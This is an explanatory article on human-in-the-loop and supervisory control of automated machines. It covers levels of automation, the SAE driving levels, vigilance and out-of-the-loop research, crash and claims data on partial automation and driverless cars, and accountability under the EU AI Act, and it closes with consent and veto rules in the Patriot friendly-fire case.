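# Human-in-the-loop oversight of autonomous machines: who controls the machine and how feedback reaches the human

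## The control loop and the places a human can hold in it

Human-in-the-loop oversight means keeping a person in a position to approve, correct or stop what an automated machine does. Car makers rely on it when they sell a car that steers itself but requires the driver to watch the road. Airlines, railways, mines and armed forces also use versions of it. Engineers have studied it since the 1960s, mostly under the name "supervisory control". The "loop" is their control loop, in which a machine stays on course by repeatedly sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result.

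### One loop, two flows

In a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a vehicle that has stopped 60 metres ahead, the sensors are a radar and a camera that measure the distance and how fast it shrinks. The controller is software that compares these measurements with the gap it has to keep and computes how hard the car should slow down. The brakes are the actuator, which turns the command into force, and the car's motion is the controlled process. As the car slows, the measurements change and the software computes a new command, repeating the cycle many times a second. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 29 metres to stop, so someone or something must apply the brakes within roughly the first second and a half.

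A driver without automation closes the same loop by watching the road, deciding what to do and pressing a pedal. When the car also has automation, two controllers share the brakes, and the designer has to route both authority and feedback. Authority is the flow of commands, which covers whose command reaches the brakes and steering and whether the other controller can cancel it. Feedback is the flow of information, which covers what the human learns about the road and the machine, and through which channel.

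Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, use a diagram in which the human works through controls and displays connected to a computer, and the computer acts on the task through actuators and sensors. Authority runs down this chain and feedback runs back up it. A driver also gets feedback through the windscreen, which bypasses the computer but shows only the road. The driver can see the stopped vehicle but needs a display to know whether the radar has registered it. An operator who drives a mining machine from an office has no windscreen, so all feedback arrives through the equipment.

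### In, on and out of the loop

The easiest way to tell the human's possible places apart is to ask what happens if the human does nothing.

A person is in the loop when the machine needs that person's action or consent before it acts. A car with only a forward collision warning (a light, sound or vibration signalling that a crash ahead is likely) relies on the driver to brake. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the stopped vehicle ahead. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. A car with automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself when the driver responds too little or not at all to an imminent crash.

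Keeping a human in the loop is cautious only where inaction is safe. A missile battery that waits for consent holds its fire, which spares a friendly aircraft but also lets an incoming missile through. A car that waits for consent to brake keeps moving, so the delay can cause a crash.

Out of the loop is a different kind of term, because it describes the state of the person and leaves the wiring of the machine alone. Someone is out of the loop who no longer knows what the machine and its surroundings are doing well enough to take over. On the designer's drawing this person may still be on the loop, with a working brake pedal. The difference lies in what their inaction means. An attentive supervisor who does nothing has looked and found no reason to act, whereas an out-of-the-loop supervisor who does nothing has made no judgement at all, and the machine cannot tell the two apart unless it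 also watches the human. (In debates about autonomous weapons the same phrase usually means a weapon that needs no human action, which is a fact about the design.)

These places apply to each function of a machine, not to the machine as a whole. A driver who steers by hand in a car with automatic emergency braking is in the loop for steering and, at the same time, on the loop for emergency braking.

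### Supervisory control, and how oversight differs from control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contributed most to the general theory of the human on the loop. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators. The broad definition requires only that a computer stand between the person and the machine, condensing data for a display or expanding a short command into detailed actions, even without immediate feedback on the result. Adaptive cruise control meets the strict definition because the driver chooses a speed and a gap to the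 car in front, and the car maintains them.

A machine that closes its own loop can respond to something unexpected, such as a stopped vehicle, without a new instruction, but one that only plays out a command cannot. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that supervisors may not know which of the two is happening, because they see and act through the computer in both cases.

They also broke the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. A driver using adaptive cruise control plans when to use it, instructs it by setting speed and gap, and monitors how it follows the traffic, making small adjustments to the setting. The driver intervenes by pressing the brake, and learns, perhaps, that the system reacts late to stationary vehicles. Feedback returns fastest within the monitoring step, more slowly between intervening and instructing, and slowest between learning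 and the next plan. The simplest case in Sheridan and Hennessy's report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. In all such systems, the human's remaining work is "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". Because each machine runs by itself between commands, one supervisor can serve several.

Lawmakers tend to ask for "human oversight" where an engineer would speak of control, and the two differ in what they can prevent. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for policy and governance measures, or measures taken after the event, that detect failures, remedy them, or give someone a reason to avoid future ones. A driver who brakes for a stopped vehicle exercises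 control, while a manufacturer that reads the crash logs a month later and changes the software exercises oversight. Oversight can help prevent a failure only if it triggers some form of control in time. For example, an alarm can help prevent a crash only if the person it alerts has a brake and enough time to press it.

The distinction between control and oversight depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, as Manheim and Homewood concede. In their example, a manager may describe a factory line with a human quality inspector as an automated process plus oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. For moving machines, the distinction usually depends on timing, and a person who can change the outcome before impact has control. Manheim and Homewood also warn against putting a human formally in the loop with only nominal authority, where the job is to approve an output that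 the computer has already fixed and nobody built the system to respect the human's judgement.

### Levels and functions

Designers wanted finer distinctions than "in the loop" and "on the loop". The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. (A separate literature covers the choice between consent and veto.) From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. At level 7 it always informs the human afterwards, at level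 8 it does so only on request, and at level 9 only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

The scale's first seven levels mostly grade authority, while the steps from 7 to 9 grade only feedback. A single number therefore represents two separate choices, which can conflict. Cummings and colleagues describe preliminary results with military personnel who matched missiles to missions on two displays. One display filtered detailed lists of missile capabilities and mission requirements, roughly level 2. The other used a search algorithm to narrow the options and a graphic to summarize them, roughly level 3. The users found that the first display created too much work and that the second left out details they needed to understand the problem.

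In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the single scale with four. Most tasks, they proposed, consist of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a designer can automate each of these to a different degree. The two safety systems in the car show what this buys:

| Function | Forward collision warning | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: radar and camera measure distance and closing speed | High: the same |
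| Analysing it | High: software predicts a crash | High: the same |
| Deciding | Low: the signal prompts the driver, who chooses to brake, steer or ignore it | High: software selects braking |
| Acting | None: the driver's foot or hands | High: the car applies the brakes |

Both systems can use the same sensors and the same prediction. They differ in the third row, which changes the consequences of an error. If the software mistakes a road sign for a stopped vehicle, the first car beeps and the second brakes hard in moving traffic.

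### The SAE levels for cars

The car industry has its own six-level scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. For most purposes, it is enough to know who must watch the road at each level and who is the fallback when the automation can no longer cope.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
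|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, within set limits | Car | The person in the driver's seat, when asked |
| 4, high automation | All the driving, within set limits | Car | Car |
| 5, full automation | All the driving, wherever a human could drive | Car | Car |

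The important division is between Level 2, where the human still drives, and Level 3, where the system does. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes the human's role up to Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor". One of the standard's drafters told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that the committee had wanted "a very bright line" between the two levels, and that the industry's "Level 2-Plus" does not exist.

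Level 3 is awkward because the person may stop watching but must stay ready to take over. According to Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (DDT stands for dynamic driving task), a Level 3 system operates on the assumption that such a person is available, while Level 4 and 5 systems do not. If the person fails to respond, the sequence in ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) ends in a last-resort fallback such as stopping in the lane.

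According to a reseller's listing, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026) keeps the level numbers 0 to 5 but rewords their labels. Level 1, for example, becomes "Driver support for steering OR speed".

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may operate at several levels in a single trip. The level assigns roles, including who must watch the road, but whether anyone is watching is an empirical question. SAE International notes that a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

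### What a level does not predict

Designers have hoped that a level of automation would predict how well people perform, as well as allocate duties, so that they could pick the right level from a table. Cummings and colleagues list the problems expected when the level is too high: fading skills, lost awareness of the situation, and slow diagnosis and takeover when the automation fails. Too low a level is expected to bring overload under time pressure, inconsistency and boredom.

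Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the pattern holds for professionals doing complex work. They went back to a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and found that only four had used anyone other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, then used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of degree of automation with that of routine performance in each group. Tau runs from −1 (more automation, worse performance) to 1 (more automation, better performance). It was 1 for airline pilots, −0.816 for military personnel on a drone-routing task outside their speciality, and 0 for the other three groups. The nuclear operators' awareness of the situation rose as more of their procedures ran automatically, a large effect in the opposite direction to the one the standard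 account predicts.

Five studies of such different tasks cannot prove that levels never matter. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method and accept that levels may predict performance in simple settings. David Kaber, whose defence of the levels they were answering, says the schemes are handy and the best researchers have to offer designers. Even if he is right, that is a weak reason to base a safety case on them, because a level number alone does not show that the human will cope.

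Some practitioners had already reached that view through experience. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their cockpit policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, autothrottle and other automatic features separately and in different combinations, and these combinations do not form a scale from less to more automation.

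Levels also hide how tasks depend on each other. Handing one row of the four-function table above to the machine can change how the human performs the others. If a driver has learned to look up only when the warning sounds, the machine does all the sensing. When the radar misses a stopped vehicle, nobody brakes, although the table still assigns deciding and acting to the human. Manheim and Homewood trace this weakness to the picture of a single loop with the human either inside or outside it. They argue that this picture draws attention to decisions and actions, while most of the failures that critics report begin earlier, when a person has to interpret sensor data or what they see.

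The SAE scheme also has a gap that matters in the running example. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of the levels, reasoning that it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. This definition is consistent, but it means that two hand-driven cars both count as Level 0 even if only one has automatic emergency braking. If neither driver reacts to the stopped vehicle, only the car with that system will brake.

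## Deciding whether a human in the loop makes the machine safer

Designers keep a person in or on the loop for three main reasons: to catch what the machine misses, to handle situations the programmers did not foresee, and to ensure that someone is answerable for what the machine does and able to stop it. These reasons depend on assumptions that hold for some machines but not for others.

Anyone who claims that a supervised machine is safer should also say what it is safer than. A supervised machine can be safer than the same machine left alone but less safe than a person doing the job by hand.

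### The second safeguard in numbers

The redundancy argument assumes that the machine misses some hazards, that a person would catch nearly all of them, and that the two fail independently, so both miss the same hazard only by coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and a person driving alone misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. Adding a supervisor who misses ten times as many hazards as the machine therefore seems to make the machine a hundred times safer.

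Nobody disputes that machines miss things. The trouble starts with the 1 in 100, which describes a person who is driving. A supervisor has a different job, and what matters is how often they fail on exactly the hazards that the machine has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses, given that the machine has missed)

If the machine misses 1 case in 1,000 and the person watching it misses half of those, together they miss 1 in 2,000. The supervisor still halves the number of misses, which may well justify the effort. But this miss rate is 50 times the 1 in 100,000 calculated by assuming that their misses are independent, and an assessor who accepted that calculation would approve the machine based on a safety margin it doesn't have.

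Part of the gap arises because the same conditions can impair both the machine and the human. A low sun can dazzle both the camera and the driver, and neither can see a stopped vehicle behind a crest. The rest arises because people who supervise a machine notice less than people who operate it.

The formula also leaves out the harm that a supervisor can do by intervening wrongly. If the person's interventions cause failures on 1 in 2,000 of the hazards that the machine would have handled, the benefit of supervision disappears and the pair again misses about 1 in 1,000. Supervising a weaker machine can also be worse than driving by hand. If the machine misses 1 hazard in 20 and its supervisor misses half of those, the pair misses 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 100 for a person driving unaided. With the same supervisor, the machine has to miss fewer than 1 in 50 for the pair to do better than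 that person.

### What watching does to the watcher

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants and flight decks, made the classic case against the independence premise in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks are monitoring and taking over, and automation makes people worse at both.

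Taking over from a machine requires practised skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner, usually when something has already gone wrong. Understanding what the process is doing also takes time, which a supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

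On monitoring, Bainbridge relied on vigilance research, especially Norman Mackworth's 1950 studies. Mackworth had people watch a pointer stepping round a blank dial and report its rare double jumps. They noticed fewer jumps as the session went on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible". That overstates the laboratory result, which is that people notice a smaller share of signals over time. In the redundancy calculation, this decline raises the supervisor's chance of missing a fault above one-half, but not to one. A road is also busier than a blank dial. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and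 Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier studies of drivers as mixed. Some found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more with the automation on, but the evidence on mental workload was conflicting.

The usual remedy for poor vigilance is an alarm, but an alarm can fail without anyone noticing. Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a gradual engine failure so well that the pilot did not know about it. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it just above the Pacific.

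Bainbridge's most quoted argument is that the human monitor has an impossible task, because a company installs the computer to make better decisions than the operator and then asks the operator to check them. This is persuasive for a refinery computer that balances dozens of variables. It is less persuasive for a car, because any driver who is looking can see that the car is about to hit a stopped vehicle without following the software's reasoning. Drivers mostly struggle to stay attentive and react in time.

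### Experiments on being out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem experimentally in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a decision. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, made the expert system fail, and measured how long people then took to decide by themselves. Low awareness of the situation accompanied slow decisions after the failure, and people who had kept some control were more aware and decided faster. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to a shift from active to passive processing. People can read someone else's decisions without building up the picture of the situation they would need to make their own. The experiment's design suits that explanation, but slower decisions at a desk are only indirect evidence about crashes.

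Kaber and Endsley then looked for a division of work that would avoid the problem. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, sharing the task with a computer in ten ways. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and left the student in manual control for a minute each time. In others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked what was on it. The students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. According to the follow-up paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), this advantage held only while the automation worked, and people who had stopped carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse when it failed.

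The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning revisited. More automation correlated with better routine performance (Kendall's tau = 0.51) but with worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34) and lower awareness of the situation (−0.29). Onnasch's team called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The harm was greatest where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. There the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −0.90, although only two experiments in that comparison had measured it.

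The dispute over this result has continued. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used their nuclear-simulator experiment to argue that the trade-off disappears when experts do realistic work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who had done the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automation guiding the operators kept working. The awareness measure tested whether operators could identify the important readings, rather than whether they knew the current values. The operators also rated their own out-of-the-loop problems much as the lumberjack effect predicts. These are good objections, but they don't show that the effect occurs among professionals, and Wickens and colleagues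 accept that this remains open.

A small experiment suggests that keeping a human in the loop can make a machine safer. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, a 2014 study, twelve professional pilots flew a simulated attack while monitoring for other signals. They responded to those signals faster than under full automation when the computer found and identified the target but left the weapon release to them, apparently because keeping one real decision made them more alert.

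### Letting the human drive and the machine watch

If people are bad at monitoring, the obvious answer is to swap the roles, so that the driver steers and brakes while automatic emergency braking stands by. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is still 1/100 × 1/1,000. But independence is now far more believable, because a radar works no worse after the driver has braked correctly ten thousand times in a row, and a person who is driving keeps both their skill and their awareness of the road.

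The swap restores independence only if the backup has its own sensors, stays switched on, and does not fail in the same circumstances as the driver, and if the driver does not come to rely on it. Kaber and Endsley recount the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit, whose crew took off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. The plane had a warning system for this error, but it failed, and the crew had relied on it instead of checking. All but one of the people on board died.

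The backup also has to be good. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites studies in which forward collision warning combined with automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by up to 50%. Using crashes as a crude proxy for missed hazards, the driver's miss rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 at best. That is a large benefit for a simple device, but far short of 1 in 100,000. Emergency braking covers only some hazards, and Cicchino notes that it works less well at high speeds and with motorcycles and trucks.

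On these numbers, a machine that misses 1 hazard in 1,000 on its own misses 1 in 2,000 with a half-attentive supervisor, which is still better than a driver with emergency braking, who misses 1 in 200. Swapping the roles is therefore right only when the machine is not yet good enough to be the main driver, and for a car on sale, deciding that requires crash data.

### Crash rates with partial automation

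Partial automation puts the driver on the loop, while emergency braking usually runs in the background. Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, asked whether cars with partial automation crash less than cars that have only the crash-avoidance systems. Her study used police reports from 17 US states and concentrated on rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on motorways, which partial automation could plausibly prevent.

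At first, crash rates for the Nissan Rogue seemed to show clearly that partial automation made the car safer. The table shows how much lower the rates were with partial automation than with the crash-avoidance systems alone, after adjustment for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

| Crash type, Nissan Rogue | On motorways | On roads with limits up to 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
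| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The right-hand column shows a larger advantage on slow local roads, where drivers rarely use partial automation and Nissan's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something other than partial automation must therefore explain at least part of the advantage, perhaps better headlights or more careful owners. Headlights are a good candidate because the lane-departure advantage was also bigger in the dark. On motorways, BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departures than BMWs with lane-departure prevention alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

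Insurance claims show the same pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, found that Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction. On BMWs, adaptive cruise control seemed to increase the reduction from 13% to 25%, but Cicchino found that those cars also had a better emergency-braking system. Adding lane centring did not reduce claims further.

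The data don't show that supervised automation makes driving safer, which a manufacturer would need to prove, but they don't prove that partial automation is useless either. IIHS acknowledges that the claims data don't record whether the system was on when the car crashed, and Cicchino's data don't either. Among owners of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, 28% never used it. The cars in Cicchino's study date from 2013 to 2019, and the crashes that partial automation could address made up only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021, so even a good system would produce a small effect.

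A supervised car's safeguards may also not be independent of one another. Cicchino points out that partial automation uses similar sensors to emergency braking, with the same limitations. If the radar misses a stopped vehicle ahead, the cruise control won't slow the car, and the emergency braking may well not activate either. The driver is then the only independent safeguard, and after an uneventful hour they may have stopped watching the road. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes, as Axios reported in *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

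### Cases that nobody foresaw

The argument from unforeseen cases is that a machine with a person will get through situations that defeat the machine alone. Designers cannot list everything that will happen on a road or in a plant, but people can reason about things they have never encountered.

People often compensate for the weaknesses of immature machines. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews with 26 safety drivers, the employees who sit behind the wheel of self-driving cars under test. The drivers had learned where the software was weak, partly from each other, and they steered, braked or took over before a problem developed. Such workarounds can hide the faults from the manufacturer and the regulator, making the machine look more reliable than it is.

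Bainbridge accepted that people can improvise, but she doubted that they stay able to when their work is automated. Operators can't rehearse unknown faults in a simulator, so they need general knowledge of how the process behaves, and they develop that knowledge only by using it. Plants train operators to follow written procedures, then rely on them to work out what to do when the procedures don't cover a situation. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Airlines can require hours of simulator training, while a person who buys a partially automated car gets a manual.

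It makes sense to rely on people where they have time to think. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown workable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while finding out what is wrong. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She thought the plant should not be built if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. By that test, human judgement suits a vehicle moving at walking pace when a strange object blocks a mine road, but not a car travelling at 72 km/h when the same object appears 60 metres ahead. The car would reach the object in three seconds, and the driver would have to start braking within about half that time to stop before hitting it.

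### Cars with nobody at the wheel

If safe driving required human improvisation, cars without a driver should crash more than cars with one. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has now driven far enough to test this. Its cars are at Level 4, so no passenger has to take over, although remote staff can advise the software when its confidence is low.

The newest comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), comes from IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo. It reports that between 2021 and 2024 the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. The researchers counted only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, and single-vehicle crashes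 were 85% less frequent. The cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The study's result depends on which crashes it counts. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes to the US government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS therefore had to judge case by case whether a person would have called the police, and it kept only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined across all companies. The study also covers only one operator's rate, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

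The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, according to a summary by Human Progress, and injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent. These results call for caution because Waymo has an interest in them and because the researchers had to build the benchmark from police reports and state mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, for every company that files reports on driverless cars, and its results point in the same direction.

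Insurance claims offer the most relevant comparison for the choice of roles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. The driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the benchmark for all drivers, and 90% fewer than the benchmark for drivers of the latest cars, which have modern assistance systems. So a human driving with a machine as backup, the arrangement that looked best on independence, did much worse than this particular machine by itself.

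All these studies compare the driverless Waymo car with human drivers, and none compares it with the same car under supervision, so they don't show that a supervisor in the driver's seat would make it less safe. IIHS found 25 police-reportable crashes during supervised Waymo driving, but without a matching mileage figure, we can't calculate a crash rate to compare with the driverless car's. The studies do show that a machine without an attentive person on board can be much safer than human drivers, within the cities and conditions its operator has chosen.

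The result also does not carry over to other software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, around 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. They also found dangerous scenarios that nobody had known about. A human supervisor would surely make this machine safer, but a human driving with the system switched off would be safer still.

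### Someone to answer for it, and someone to stop it

The remaining argument is partly moral. When a machine kills someone, people want a person who can explain the death and answer for it, and a person who could have stopped it. A person on the loop can satisfy one of these demands without satisfying the other.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that humans have meaningful control over an autonomous system if it meets two conditions, which Mukherjee and colleagues apply to drivers of partially automated cars. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the actual circumstances. A car that drives into a stopped vehicle because its software filters out stationary objects fails this condition, since everyone involved had a reason to want it to brake. Under the tracing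 condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed, deployed or used the system. In the original theory, that person must also understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. An untrained driver who believes that the car detects everything is unlikely to meet this requirement.

Neither condition requires a human driver. A driverless car could in principle meet both if it responded to the right reasons and an engineer or manager understood it and accepted responsibility, while a driver with a working brake pedal may meet neither. The theory is useful for countering the idea that any human presence amounts to control, but it does not give an assessor a number or a test.

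Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the operator of a badly designed system who has only nominal control but takes the blame when it fails, protecting the machine and its maker as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, stress that this allows faulty systems to stay in use. It is a safety problem as much as an injustice, because a manufacturer that can attribute each crash to an inattentive driver has less reason to correct the design. Mukherjee and colleagues cite evidence that people blame the driver of a partially automated car even for crashes the driver had little chance of preventing.

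The threat of blame can't prevent a vigilance decrement, which affects motivated people too. It may deter a driver who would otherwise choose to watch a film, and blame can also be defended as necessary if anyone is to be answerable at all. Chiodo and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. A brake pedal gives the driver the power to intervene, but the other three conditions depend on training, working conditions and the person, and blaming the driver afterwards supplies none of them.

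They also find a trade-off between how much the human contributes and how easy it is to assign responsibility. If the human can only let the machine proceed or stop it, responsibility is easy to assign but the human contributes little. If the human and machine pass the work back and forth, the human contributes more and the process is easier to explain, but it is harder to tell who made the decision.

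Ben Green, who studies technology policy, raised a related objection in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe. He proposed that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. His subject was courts and welfare offices, but the burden of proof he recommends is even better suited to machines that move, because their supervisors have less time to respond.

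There is a better case for letting a person stop the machine, provided that stopping is safe. Stopping a mining truck costs money, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in the fast lane replaces one hazard with another. An emergency stop therefore adds safety only if stopping ends the danger and the person can see the danger in time.

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), the overseer must know the system's capabilities and limits, be able to detect and address problems, avoid over-relying on the system, and be able to stop or modify its operation. These requirements overlap heavily with the conditions that Chiodo and colleagues use, and they include overreliance,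 which earlier rules on emergency stops did not mention. Designers can make good oversight possible, but neither they nor the law can ensure that the overseer pays attention.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates matter little for cars, because the Act leaves motor vehicles, civil aircraft and trains to their own approval laws. Article 14 does not apply to them directly, and the Commission only has to take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Vehicle approval rules therefore determine whether a carmaker must show that an ordinary driver can supervise its Level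 2 system in practice. The Act also excludes systems built solely for military use, so it does not cover air defence.

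## Deciding who prevails when human and machine disagree

A person who can intervene will sometimes disagree with what the machine is doing, so the designer has to decide in advance whose command reaches the brakes, the tail or the launcher. Designers use five rules, each of which prevents one kind of error but allows another.

| Rule | Error it guards against | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
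| Consent: the machine acts only if a person approves | The machine acts wrongly and the person notices | The person approves a mistake, or answers too late |
| Veto: the machine acts unless a person stops it in time | The person is slow or absent | The machine acts wrongly before anyone can stop it |
| Human override: the person's command replaces the machine's | Machine errors that the person notices | Human errors, including commands given by accident |
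| Machine override: the machine refuses or replaces the person's command | Human error and incapacity | Machine errors, especially from bad sensor data |
| Shared control: both act on the same control at once | Large errors by one that the other resists | Errors that one makes and the other goes along with |

Many machines combine several of these rules, and in several of the accidents below the people involved were mistaken about which one applied.

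### Consent and veto in a Patriot battery

The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, can work by consent or by veto. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience working with Army air defence, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to authorize each shot, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

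On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was coming in to land, killing both crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) estimates that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

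A minute gave the crew enough time to overrule the computer, but they had almost no information on which to base that decision. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had little information about the wider air picture. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

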